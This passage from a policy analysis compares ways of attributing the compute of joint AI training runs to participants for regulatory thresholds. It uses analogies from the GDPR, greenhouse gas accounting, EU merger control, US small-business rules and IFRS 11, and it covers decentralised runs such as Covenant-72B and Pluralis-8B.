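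Under Article 82, each organisation that bears some responsibility for damage is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them. Suppose A, B and C unlawfully processed someone's data and caused €1 million of damage, for which they were 50%, 30% and 20% responsible. The victim could recover the whole million from B, which could then claim €500,000 from A and €200,000 from C. An organisation is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. An authority imposing a fine, by contrast, must take account of each organisation's degree of responsibility.

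The GDPR holds each controller fully responsible to the victim and divides that responsibility among the controllers by share. A compute rule could similarly have the regulator count the whole run toward each participant, while leaving the partners to agree on who runs the tests and how to split the cost.

The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In 2018 it held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community was a joint controller of notes that its members took while preaching door to door, even if the community never had access to them. Organising, coordinating and encouraging the preaching was enough. A coordinator that directs a training run but never holds the weights is in a similar position.

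The court went further in December 2025, in a case about a false advertisement on an online marketplace run by the company Russmedia. The operator had no control over the advertisement's content (EU Law Analysis, 2025), but the court still treated it as a joint controller with the advertiser. Among the reasons Mondaq lists are that the operator could use advertisements for its own commercial purposes and set the terms on which they appeared. By analogy, a host that plans to use the trained model in its own products would be more than a supplier of machines.

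In an earlier case, Fashion ID, an adviser to the court warned that such a broad approach could go too far. If making the processing possible were enough, he argued, an internet provider or even an electricity company might be a joint controller. Full attribution has the same problem when its test for participation is too loose.

Joint controllers under the GDPR differ from participants in a training run in several ways. Joint controllers are the organisations that make the important decisions about how data is processed. A contractor that processes data on their instructions is a "processor", and is liable only if it breaks the rules for processors or departs from lawful instructions. An operator that trains a model for a fee would often be closer to a processor, yet the participation test normally counts it as a participant. The GDPR is therefore a better precedent for attributing the whole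 run to each organisation that directs it than for doing so to everyone who carries it out.

Joint control also covers only the stages that the organisations decide on together. In Fashion ID (2019), the court held that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By that reasoning, B and C could share responsibility for training the model but not for how A later deploys it.

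The GDPR's rules on joint control also involve no running total. An organisation either is a joint controller of a particular operation or it is not, so the law offers no guidance on whether to add one joint run to another. (The EU is revising the GDPR, and member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, reports White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.)

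The right to recover money from the others is probably the hardest part to carry over. Article 82 applies after damage has occurred, and money is easy to divide, but a compute threshold imposes duties before any harm occurs. C can ask A to pay for its lawyers and its share of the tests, but C would still legally be a developer above the threshold.

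## Dividing the compute by share

In the running example, university C supplies a fifth of the computing, and full attribution counts the whole run toward it. Proportional attribution would count only that fifth. If C is the training compute of a joint run and sᵢ is the share of participant i, that participant's count is

sᵢ × C

and the shares of all participants add up to 1. (C here is an amount of compute, as in the earlier formulas, and not the university.) An organisation that takes part in several joint runs adds up its shares of them, plus the whole of any run it carried out alone.

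In the running example, the shares of 50%, 30% and 20% are based on the computing that each partner supplied. The definition doesn't require this basis, and a different one can change which partners pass the threshold.

### What to divide by

A regulator could base each partner's share on the chip-hours it supplied, the money it paid, its ownership of a joint company or its votes. It could also divide the compute equally. The first four methods tend to give similar shares when the partners contribute the same things in the same proportions, but they can give very different shares when one partner brings chips and another brings staff.

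Suppose companies D and E set up a joint company to train a model with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. D supplies all the chips, which would cost about $250 million to rent. E supplies the researchers and engineers, who cost $50 million. D owns 60% of the joint company and E owns 40%, but E appoints two of the three directors because its staff are designing the model.

| Basis for the shares | D's share | E's share | D's count (× 10^26) | E's count (× 10^26) | Above 10^26 |
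|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours supplied | 100% | 0% | 1.8 | 0 | D |
| Value of contributions | 83% | 17% | 1.5 | 0.3 | D |
| Ownership | 60% | 40% | 1.08 | 0.72 | D |
| Equal parts | 50% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| Votes on the board | 33% | 67% | 0.6 | 1.2 | E |

Chip-hours come closest to what the rule measures, and a host can check them against its logs. They need adjusting for chip speed, because an H100 can perform about three times as many operations per hour as an A100. If one partner supplied a million H100 hours and another a million A100 hours, at the same utilisation, their shares of the FLOP would be 76% and 24%. The drawback is that E's count is zero, although its staff designed the model.

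Money can cover both chips and staff, but only if someone puts a price on contributions in kind. The partners would normally do that in their own contract. If D and E valued E's staff at $200 million instead of $50 million, D's share would fall to 56% and neither company would be above the threshold. An auditor could challenge that figure, but there is no market price for a particular research team. (Some US bills use spending as a test in its own right.)

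Ownership shares are easy to look up when the partners have a joint company. A, B and university C have only an agreement, so they have no shareholdings to compare. Voting shares measure influence poorly, since a partner with 51% of the votes may be able to decide everything. Dividing the compute equally requires only a list of participants, but it would attribute as much to a partner that supplied 2% of the chips as to one that supplied 90%.

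Chip-hours adjusted for chip speed seem the best basis for a rule about compute. Compute rented from an outside cloud company should count toward the partner that pays for it. Otherwise no partner would be credited with that part of the run, and the shares would add up to less than 1.

### Why a large run can cover nobody

Let T now stand for the compute threshold. A participant passes it only if sᵢ × C is greater than T. If the partner with the largest share doesn't pass, nobody does, so a run covers no one whenever

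largest share × C ≤ T

In the running example, A's half of the run is 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A would have to supply more than 1/1.8 of the compute, or about 56%, to exceed the threshold. With their present shares, the three partners could increase the run to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold, without any of them exceeding it.

With n equal partners, each has a share of 1/n and a count of C/n. Nobody is above the threshold once

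n ≥ C/T

Two equal partners can share a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP without either passing the threshold, and ten can share a run of 10^27. Unequal shares never reduce the number of partners needed, because the largest of n shares is always at least 1/n of the total. A run of C FLOP therefore needs at least C/T partners to keep all of them from passing a threshold of T.

The loophole is easiest to use just above the threshold, where a company needs only one equal partner. Ten partners would be much harder to organise, since each would have to supply a tenth of a very expensive run and would presumably want the model, or a say in it, in return. A law that counts affiliates together stops a company from dividing a run among its own subsidiaries, but not from sharing it with independent partners. Partners may also end up below the threshold without trying to avoid it. A, B and university C may have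 joined forces simply because none of them had enough chips.

This is a serious fault in a rule meant to find dangerous models, because a model's capabilities depend on the whole run. Lowering the threshold for shares would only partly fix it. At 10^25 FLOP, the rule would cover all three partners in the example, but it would also cover a company with half of a 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP run, which is well below the size that worried lawmakers. A better solution is to compare the whole run with the threshold and use shares only afterwards, to split whatever the partners have to divide.

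Dividing compute by share only partly corrects the overcount that comes from adding up many small runs. A company that supplies half the compute for each of ten runs of 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP is still assigned a total of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^26 under full attribution.

### Where division works

Because the shares add up to the run's total compute, a statistician can sum every company's count to get the industry's total without removing duplicates. This would suit the compute databases that Dean and Larsen propose, at least for the published totals.

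Dividing the compute also means that no partner pays for computing that another one used. If a regulator charged developers $1 million for every 10^25 FLOP to cover inspections, the partners would owe $18 million for the run, of which A would pay $9 million, B $5.4 million and the university $3.6 million. Under full attribution, each would owe $18 million, and the regulator would collect $54 million for inspecting one model.

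Quotas work similarly. If each company could use only a fixed amount of training compute a year, full attribution would charge the whole of a joint run against every partner's quota. Companies would then have a reason to train separate models even when one shared model would use less compute. With division, a new partner takes over part of A's count, and the total charged against all the quotas still equals the compute used.

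The threshold problem disappears here because the charge rises steadily with compute, but it returns if the rule contains an exemption. If the first 10^26 FLOP were free, a company training the same model alone would pay for 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, while A, B and the university would each be within their own exemption and pay nothing. The regulator could avoid this by applying the exemption once per run instead of once per participant.

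### Ownership and control in greenhouse gas accounts

Companies that share a factory or a power plant have a similar problem when they report emissions. Most of them follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The protocol is meant to help companies account fairly for their emissions so they can plan reductions and report to outsiders.

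The current edition of the GHG Protocol's Corporate Standard, which dates from 2004, lets companies choose between two approaches to counting emissions. *Corporate Standard Revisions* (GHG Protocol, 2025) quotes both options in full. Under the equity-share approach, a company counts emissions from an operation according to its share of the equity. Under the control approach, it counts 100% of the emissions from operations it controls and none from those in which it has an interest but no control. Companies that choose the control approach must also choose between financial control (roughly, the ability to direct an operation's policies to benefit from it) and operational control.

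Suppose company X owns 60% of a power plant and controls it, and company Y owns the other 40%. The plant emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If both companies use equity share, X reports 600,000 tonnes and Y reports 400,000. If both use control, X reports the full million and Y reports nothing. Either way the total is right. But if X uses control and Y uses equity share, they report a total of 1.4 million tonnes, and if X uses equity share and Y uses control, they report only 600,000. Dividing by share gives correct totals only when every partner uses the same rule.

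Companies may soon lose the equity-share option, because the experts revising the standard propose to require consolidation by control, partly to make companies' figures easier to compare. Only 2% of the companies that publicly disclosed emissions in 2023 through CDP, a disclosure platform, used equity share, according to GHG Protocol. The latest proposal, in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for July, is to recommend financial control and keep operational control as an alternative. The proposals are not final, and GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) schedules a consultation draft for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the end of 2028, about a year later than the previous plan. Until then, companies may still use equity share.

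Ownership would still play a role in the new standard, but a smaller one. Y would leave the plant out of its direct emissions but report 400,000 tonnes in a separate category for investments. X would include the full million tonnes in its inventory, and the draft encourages it to show how much of that corresponds to its own stake and how much to the other owners' stakes. A compute register could similarly list the whole run under one party, with the partners' shares in a separate column. Adding the two columns together would count the partners' shares twice.

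The working group also had trouble with leased equipment, which matters for compute because developers rent so many of their chips. One member pointed out in July that a company could lower its reported direct emissions by leasing assets instead of owning them, without changing what the assets emit. In a poll on whose direct emissions a leased asset's emissions should count as, 13 of 42 members wanted to follow the balance sheet, 9 preferred to go by who has the right to use the asset, 12 wanted it to depend on the company's chosen type of control, and 8 abstained.

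### Equal parts in EU merger control

The European Commission reviews mergers that are large enough to matter across the EU, and it judges their size mainly by turnover. Under the main test in the Merger Regulation, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2004), the companies must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. (There is an alternative test with lower figures, and an exception for companies that do most of their EU business in one and the same country.)

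When merging companies already run a joint venture together, Article 5(5)(b) divides the venture's sales to third parties equally between them. Sales between the venture and its parents don't count. The European Commission (2008) explains in its notice on jurisdiction that the parents' shares of the capital or votes don't affect the split. When a merging company runs a venture with a company outside the merger, the Commission similarly divides the venture's turnover by the number of companies that jointly control it.

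Suppose X and Y plan to merge. X has €180 million of EU turnover of its own and owns 30% of a joint venture with Y that sells €200 million a year to outsiders in the EU. An equal split adds €100 million, which brings X to €280 million, above the €250 million threshold. A split by ownership would add only €60 million, leaving X below the threshold at €240 million.

The calculation can ignore ownership because its only purpose is to decide which authority examines the merger. The Commission says it needs criteria that make jurisdiction easy to verify. An official can count the parent companies more easily than weigh their contributions. An equal split might likewise serve as a fallback for compute when the partners haven't kept usable records.

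EU merger law also avoids the worst effect of division. The €5 billion test adds the companies' turnovers together, so it counts both halves of their joint venture's turnover. The split can affect only the tests that each company has to meet separately. A company that has sole control of a subsidiary normally counts all of the subsidiary's turnover, even if it owns only 60% of the shares.

The regulation also has a rule against splitting deals over time. When the same parties buy and sell parts of a business in two or more transactions within two years, Article 5(2) treats the transactions as a single deal made on the date of the last one. Partners in a training run could divide it into successive contracts, so a compute rule would need a similar rule.

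Regulators also have to decide how to treat a new company that partners set up to act for them. Noerr's *Turnover calculation of joint ventures in EU merger control* (2020) describes a 2020 case about a joint venture of the cement makers HeidelbergCement and Schwenk, in which the EU's General Court looked behind the venture to the companies that had essentially initiated, organised and financed the purchase. In merger control, this can bring a deal within the Commission's jurisdiction, because the parents' own turnovers then count separately. Under proportional attribution, looking behind a joint company could instead take a training run outside a regulator's scope. If A, B and the university trained their model through a joint company, its count of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would put it above the threshold, but dividing the run among its owners would leave nobody above it.

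### Shares of work in small-business contracting

The US government reserves some contracts for small businesses. The Small Business Administration (SBA) decides which firms qualify, usually by their receipts or number of employees. Firms that want these contracts have a reason to appear small, just as AI developers have a reason to stay below a compute threshold.

Since 2004, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) has required a firm to include its proportionate share of a joint venture's receipts in its own. The SBA explained in the Federal Register's *Consolidation of Mentor-Protégé Programs and Other Government Contracting Amendments; Correction* (2022) that it does this to properly account for all the firm's revenues and employees. But according to SmallGovCon's *SBA Clarifies How to Calculate Joint Venture Receipts*, "proportionate share" could reasonably have meant either each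 partner's ownership share, often 51% and 49%, or its share of the work.

In 2020, the Small Business Administration chose to divide a joint venture's receipts among its members by the share of work each does. In an example from the 2022 edition of its rules (Small Business Administration, 2022), a joint venture of firms A and B wins a $10 million contract. Subcontractors do half the work, A does $2 million of the rest, and B does $3 million. A has done 40% of the venture's own work, so it must add 40% of the whole contract, or $4 million, to its receipts. If the split were based on ownership, a firm with a 51% stake would add $5.1 million.

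A's share includes part of the subcontractors' work as well as its own. For a training run, the partners would divide any computing they rented jointly from outsiders in proportion to what each supplied itself. That is a sensible default if they haven't agreed on who pays for it.

SBA uses ownership in two cases. One is when the joint venture has its own workforce to carry out contracts, so the partners do no work to compare. The other is when SBA counts employees instead of receipts, after leaving out anyone a partner has already counted. eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?* shows that these rules still applied in August 2026, although the worked example was no longer in the text.

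To decide whether a joint venture itself is small, SBA looks at the size of the partners rather than their shares. Normally every partner must be small on its own, except in approved pairs of a larger mentor firm and a small protégé. If the venture has its own workforce, SBA adds up the revenues or employees of all the partners. Two large firms therefore can't win a reserved contract by dividing it between them. If a venture makes new offers more than two years after its first award, SBA treats its partners as affiliated and adds up their sizes.

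A compute law could likewise test the joint run as a whole and use shares only to track how much computing each partner used over the year.

### Counting joint work in statistics

People who compare universities or countries by their research papers have to decide how to count papers with several authors. Full counting gives each university or country involved credit for a whole paper, while fractional counting divides the credit for one paper among them. If a paper has two authors from one university and one each from two others, full counting credits each university with one paper. Fractional counting gives each university a third if the credit is split equally among institutions, or a half, a quarter and a quarter if it is split equally among authors.

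Full counting measures how many papers a university took part in. Fractional counting is better for comparing shares of the world's output, because the credits for each paper add up to one. It also keeps a university from looking more productive just because its researchers join large collaborations. But it doesn't show who did most of the work, since authors rarely contribute equally.

Statistics on AI models involve the same choice. Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models can list several organisations and countries for each model, but it gives training compute, where known, only as a single total. Anyone who wants to divide the compute among the organisations has to find their shares elsewhere or assume them.

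Suppose A is in the United States, while B and university C are in France. Their run is one entry that lists both countries and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose all other training that year used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the United States and 1 × 10^26 in France. The true total for the two countries is 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

| How the analyst treats the joint run | United States (× 10^26) | France (× 10^26) | Sum (× 10^26) |
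|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run for each country | 4.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Equal parts by country | 3.9 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Equal parts by organisation | 3.6 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The first method overstates the total by 31%. The other two give the correct total but different shares for France, because France is one of the two countries and has two of the three organisations. If an analyst instead grouped the entries by the exact contents of the country field, the joint run would go into a third group, "United States and France", and neither country's figure would include any of it.

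Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses full counting in its tally of notable models by country, which is based on Epoch AI's data. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, and the report notes in a footnote that double counting can occur. The tally for 2025 gives the United States 50 models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Double counting a joint project adds only one model to a country's tally, but it can distort a sum of compute more, because a single very large run can outweigh dozens of small ones.

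Precise shares often add little because the compute estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels an entry "confident" if its figures are accurate to within a factor of three, and its most speculative entries may be wrong by a factor of thirty. With errors that large, it hardly matters whether B's share is 30% or 33%. Counting the whole run twice is still worth avoiding, because it always overstates the total.

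### An illustration: who was needed to cross the threshold

The Shapley–Shubik index can measure how much each partner mattered for crossing the threshold, which shares of the compute don't show. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised it in 1954 to measure power in voting bodies, where a member with few votes may still decide whether a proposal passes. Applying it to compute is an illustration here, not an established method of attribution.

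If the partners join the run one at a time, each adding its compute, one of them will take the total above 10^26 FLOP. That partner gets the credit. A partner's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders (six for three partners) in which it gets the credit.

| Order of joining | Running total (× 10^26) | Who takes it above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 1.44, 1.8 | B |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 1.26, 1.8 | C |
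| B, A, C | 0.54, 1.44, 1.8 | A |
| B, C, A | 0.54, 0.9, 1.8 | A |
| C, A, B | 0.36, 1.26, 1.8 | A |
| C, B, A | 0.36, 0.9, 1.8 | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and the university in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. B supplies 1.5 times as much compute as the university but has the same index, because either of them can pass the threshold with A, and the two can't pass it without A.

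If a regulator used these indices as shares of the run, A's count would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold, and the other two would each have 0.3 × 10^26. This doesn't fix the weakness of division in every case, because two equal partners in the same run would each have an index of 1/2 and a count of 0.9 × 10^26, as before.

The index also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, no two partners could reach it together, since even A and B have only 1.44 × 10^26 between them. All three would be equally necessary, so each would have an index of 1/3 and a count of 0.6 × 10^26, although A would still supply half the compute.

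## Assigning the compute to whoever controls the weights

Control-based attribution counts the whole run toward whoever controls the resulting model's weights, regardless of who supplied the chips. An organisation's total is the combined training compute of all models whose weights it controls, whether it trained them alone or with partners. In the running example, the whole run counts toward A and none of it toward B or university C.

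The rule is easy to apply in that case because A holds the weights and makes every decision about them. In other joint runs, one partner may hold the weight files, another may have the right to use them, and a third may have the power to stop a release.

### Four kinds of control

People who talk about controlling a model's weights may mean any of the following:

- Physical possession: the weights are on disks that the organisation owns or runs.
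- Technical access: its staff have the passwords, keys and software to read, run or change the weights.
- The legal right to use or license: a contract or licence lets it use the model, or lets it allow others to.
- A veto over release: the others may not publish the model without its consent.

A data centre that stores the weights in an encrypted file possesses them but can't access them. An engineer on loan from another company may have access for a month but no rights to the weights. A funder may have only a veto.

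Access and the right to use matter most for attribution, because an organisation with both can run the model and change it. It can have access through a contractor that must follow its instructions, so a company doesn't lower its count by paying someone else to store and run the model. A veto can stop a release, but it gives its holder no means of testing or fixing anything. (A thief with a working copy has access without rights and plainly controls that copy, but thieves don't file reports.)

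### Why duties should follow control

Once a run passes a threshold, somebody has to test the model, keep it secure, respond to incidents and perhaps withdraw it. Each of these duties requires some control of the weights.

| Duty | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Technical access |
| Keep the weights secure | Possession, or authority over whoever has it |
| Respond to an incident | Technical access and the right to change the model in use |
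| Withdraw the model | The right to end other people's use, and no copies out of reach |

A partner without control can only ask the controller to carry out these duties. Counting the compute toward the controller therefore makes sense, because the organisation above the threshold can then carry them out itself.

The argument is strongest for the duties to secure a model and to withdraw it. It is weaker for testing, since an outside laboratory can test a model online if the controller lets it. Some duties do not require control of the weights. For example, any partner that knows the facts can notify a regulator. Some choices that make a model safer, such as which data to leave out, are also made before the weights exist.

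The rule avoids the main faults of the alternatives, because extra partners don't lower A's count and the university isn't treated as a large developer.

This rule assigns no compute to B, even if B's engineers ran the training and could repeat it. A regulator that wants to know who could build a large model, and not just who has one, needs another rule. Control of the weights is also a poor basis for measuring how much computing a company uses in a year, because the computing would still have taken place if A deleted the model.

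### Joint control in accounting

*International Financial Reporting Standard 11 Joint Arrangements*, part of the accounting rules that companies in many countries follow, sets out a test for joint control. Parties have joint control of an arrangement when they have agreed by contract to share control and decisions about its main activities require the unanimous consent of those who share it. Other parties can take part in the arrangement without having joint control.

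The standard's first worked example happens to use the same figures as the running example, but for votes instead of shares of compute. A has 50% of the votes, B has 30% and C has 20%, and decisions need at least 75%. A and B together have 80%, A and C have 70%, and B and C have 50%. No decision can pass unless A and B agree, so those two have joint control. A can block any decision, but it can't control the arrangement alone.

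If the three partners decided about the weights in this way instead of leaving everything to A, A and B would each be assigned the full 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the university would still be assigned none. Splitting the run between the two controllers would bring back the main fault of proportional attribution, because each would be assigned only 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

If decisions needed 70% of the votes instead of 75%, A could decide with either B or the university. Under IFRS 11, nobody would then have joint control unless the contract specified which partners must agree. That does little harm in accounting, where other standards cover the partners' interests, but a compute rule that copied this test would assign the run's compute to nobody.

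It would be better to count the run toward every partner whose vote can be decisive in some combination. At 70% that means all three partners. At 75% it means only A and B, because the university's vote never changes the result. (Its Shapley–Shubik index for these votes would be zero.)

The standard also distinguishes a say in the main decisions from rights that merely protect a party. For a model, the main decisions are presumably those about copying, changing, deploying and releasing it. If the university can only forbid the others to use its name in advertising, it doesn't share control. A partner that can veto only release is harder to classify. Release is surely a main decision because it can't be undone, but A could still use the model privately as it liked. It seems reasonable to count the run toward a partner with a veto over release only if the veto also covers deployment.

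A partner can copy model weights, unlike a jointly owned factory. A contract may require A and B to agree on every decision while A's engineers hold a complete copy that they could use immediately. Joint control therefore also requires a technical arrangement, such as encrypting the weights so that decrypting them takes a key from each partner. Without one, whoever has the copy can act alone in practice, and a regulator should expect that partner to secure the copy.

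### Before there are weights to control

Some duties arise before a model is finished. A law may require a developer to announce a large run in advance, and the EU's duty to notify can begin before training ends. If compute is attributed only to whoever controls the weights, no organisation has any compute attributed to it at that stage, which is when a regulator could most easily influence the run.

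The gap is a little narrower than it looks, because a model has weights from the first step of training and developers save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. But early checkpoints are of little use, and the host or operator that handles them may have no claim to the finished model.

A regulator therefore has to go by contractual rights to the future model. Before and during training, the planned compute would count toward each partner due to control the finished weights, alone or jointly. After delivery, actual control would replace the contract as the test. In the running example, A's count would be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP from the day the partners signed, although at a steady pace the 100-day run wouldn't pass 10^26 until day 56.

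The accounting standard IFRS 11 gives some idea of what to look for. Under the standard, an enforceable agreement is often but not always in writing, and documented discussions can be evidence of one. Such agreements generally cover the project's purpose and duration, how the parties make decisions, what each contributes and how they share the assets. For a training run, the regulator would also want to know who receives the weights, when, and on what conditions.

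Conditional rights to the weights are likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose the agreement lets B buy a copy of the weights for $50 million at any time in the year after training. B may never want one, but A can't refuse to sell, so it seems right to count the run toward B from the start. This reasoning wouldn't apply if A could refuse. When an agreement doesn't mention the weights, a sensible default would be to count the run toward every participant, which would give the partners a reason to settle the matter before they begin.

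Plans can also change during a run. IFRS 11 requires companies to reassess joint control when the facts change, and a compute rule would need a similar requirement. If A went bankrupt on day 60 and B took over the checkpoints and finished the run, B's count should be the full 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Counting only the 40% after the takeover would leave out most of the compute used to train the model.

This answers most of the timing objection, but it makes the rule depend on promises. Nobody can verify before delivery that B will get nothing. A false agreement might be discovered only when B turned out to have the model.

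### A holder in name only

Suppose A, B and the university set up a company, N, with two employees and $10,000 in the bank, and agree that N will own the weights. The rule, read literally, counts 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP toward N and nothing toward the other three. N couldn't pay for serious security or testing. If the law had a revenue test like California's, N might also be exempt from most of the duties. Adding the revenue of N's affiliates would help only if one of the partners controlled N, and A's half of the shares might not give it control.

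The reply is that a regulator can treat whoever directs N as controlling the weights. Relevant facts include who appoints N's directors, who pays its bills, whose machines store the weights, and whether A can use the model without asking permission. If N does whatever A and B agree on, A and B control the weights jointly, and all of the run's compute counts toward each of them instead of being divided between them, as it would be under proportional attribution.

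Accountants do something similar when partners put their joint assets into a separate company. Under IFRS 11, they start from the company's legal form, which normally separates its assets from those of its owners, but the partners' contract and other facts can override that separation. In one example, two owners of a company agree that each has an interest in its assets and is liable for a specified share of its debts. This agreement can lead accountants to treat the assets as the owners' own.

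The standard does consider legal form, however. In 2015 the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which advises on how to apply the standards, accepted that two similar arrangements could be treated differently because only one used a separate company. It reasoned that a separate company changes the parties' rights. This reasoning applies less to model weights, because A can run a copy just as easily when N owns it. A compute rule should therefore rely less on legal form than accountants do.

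Checking who controls the holder doesn't help if N is truly independent. A foundation with its own board might receive the weights and decide what to do with them without taking instructions from anyone. It would then be right to count the run toward the foundation, even if it had little money. Lawmakers could require the partners to fund the foundation's safety work before handing over the weights.

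### Copies, storage, release and dissolution

If A and B each receive a copy that they may use freely, each controls its own copy and each has a count of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. This isn't joint control, because neither needs the other's consent. For instance, A can't withdraw the model from B's customers. If B may use its copy only for internal research, B still has to protect that copy. If B can only send questions to a model on A's machines, B has no copy and the run doesn't count toward B's compute.

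If a host stores A's weights but is not allowed to use them, the run should count toward A alone, even though the host possesses the weights and may have technical access to them. Otherwise, large cloud companies would be assigned the compute for every model their customers stored with them. A would have to make sure the host protected the weights, for instance through its contract. If the host began using the model in its own products with A's permission, it would become a controller as well.

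Open release is the hardest of these cases for the rule, because everyone who downloads the weights then controls a copy. If compute were assigned by present control, A could release the model and then argue that it no longer had any special control over it. Releasing the weights, the one step that nobody can reverse, would then free A of its duties. The compute should instead stay assigned to whoever was last able to withhold the weights.

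That answers the question of attribution, but it weakens the argument that duties should go to whoever can carry them out. After a release, A can publish warnings, correct later versions and take down its own download page, but it can't secure the weights or withdraw the model. A licence with restrictions, such as BLOOM's, leaves the developers some legal rights against misuse and very little practical power. Testing therefore has to happen before the release. (Someone who downloads the model and trains it further raises a separate question.)

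A consortium may dissolve after releasing its model. If it was a loose collaboration, no organisation may be left to answer a regulator's questions or keep the test records. Partners could avoid this problem by naming a successor in their agreement. For BLOOM, the natural successor would be Hugging Face. If a consortium dissolves without releasing the weights, the run should count toward whichever members take copies.

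### Training over the internet

In all these cases, somebody has the complete weights at some point, but that may not be true of every model that many contributors train over the internet.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one central organisation coordinates work across several distant data centres. Decentralised training uses computing that a community provides, without a central coordinator. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* instead applies "decentralized" to a single developer that trains in several data centres. Kryś and colleagues would call that distributed, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Such a run poses no attribution problem if one company owns all of it.

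Contributors can share the work in two main ways. Each can train a complete copy of the model on part of the data, then exchange compressed summaries of what its copy has learned with the others. Or each can hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to whoever holds the next layers. Every contributor has all the weights in the first arrangement but not in the second.

The table compares three runs.

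| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (2026) | Pluralis-8B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | About 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Contributors | Up to 14 nodes at a time | About 20 or over 70, depending on the source | 176 operators with 330 nodes |
| Who could join | Approved contributors | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a limit |
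| What each contributor's node held | The complete model | The complete model | One of seven parts |

The start-up Prime Intellect developed INTELLECT-1, and its compute figure is from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). INTELLECT-2 involved more than 800 nodes (single machines or groups of machines working as a unit), but they further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect returned to centralised training for INTELLECT-3.

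*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second run, which the start-up Covenant AI led. The formula from parameters and tokens gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than for BLOOM. Reports differ on how many contributors took part. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) mentions about 20, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, while TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* gives more than 70. The lower figure may be the number active at one time and the higher one the total who joined.

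All three runs were far below the thresholds for the most powerful models. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, one would pass 10^26 FLOP less than two years after Covenant-72B. A trend based on a handful of projects is unreliable, though, and Epoch AI thought it unlikely that such projects would gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. It also calculated that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, which would pass the EU's upper threshold but not the American one.

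### Open runs with a coordinator

Anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B, but the run had a coordinator. Lidin and colleagues describe a program called a validator, which scored contributors' updates, partly by how much they reduced the model's error on small samples of data, and chose which updates to include in each round. The developers also lengthened the training schedule when too few contributors took part, and changed a setting when progress slowed near the end. Covenant AI therefore directed the run much as A's engineers might direct an ordinary one.

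Control of the weights is less clear. Every contributor had a complete copy during training, and people could join and leave freely, so the model was to some extent public before its official release under an open licence. Perhaps nobody could have withheld the weights at the end. The last real chance to keep them private was when Covenant AI decided to train in the open, so it makes sense to treat that decision as the release and count the run toward Covenant AI.

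Pluralis-8B is closer to a run in which nobody has the complete model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026. The company divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and each contributor's node held one. Separate programs passed data between stages but held no weights.

Unlike the contributors, Pluralis held every part of the model on its own machines. It ran all the nodes for the first and last stages and four in each of the five stages between them. It saved checkpoints every 500 steps. It also ran the service that admitted contributors, and could exclude one by declining to renew that contributor's credentials. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on particular Pluralis nodes. Under control-based attribution, all 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP count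 toward Pluralis.

Proportional attribution would instead credit Pluralis with about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper lists the combined peak speed of the nodes in each stage for a period in the middle of the run. The two stages that only Pluralis served had 30% of the total, and if its other 20 nodes were equally fast, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the capacity. The 176 outside operators would share the rest, an average of 8 × 10^19 FLOP each, which one A100 could do in three days at its peak speed.

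Full attribution depends on who counts as a participant. An average operator contributed only about 0.25% of Pluralis-8B, so the run would probably count toward Pluralis alone. A contributor that did 5% of the work on Covenant-72B would have a better claim to be a participant, and the full 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP might then count toward it.

### When nobody has the complete weights

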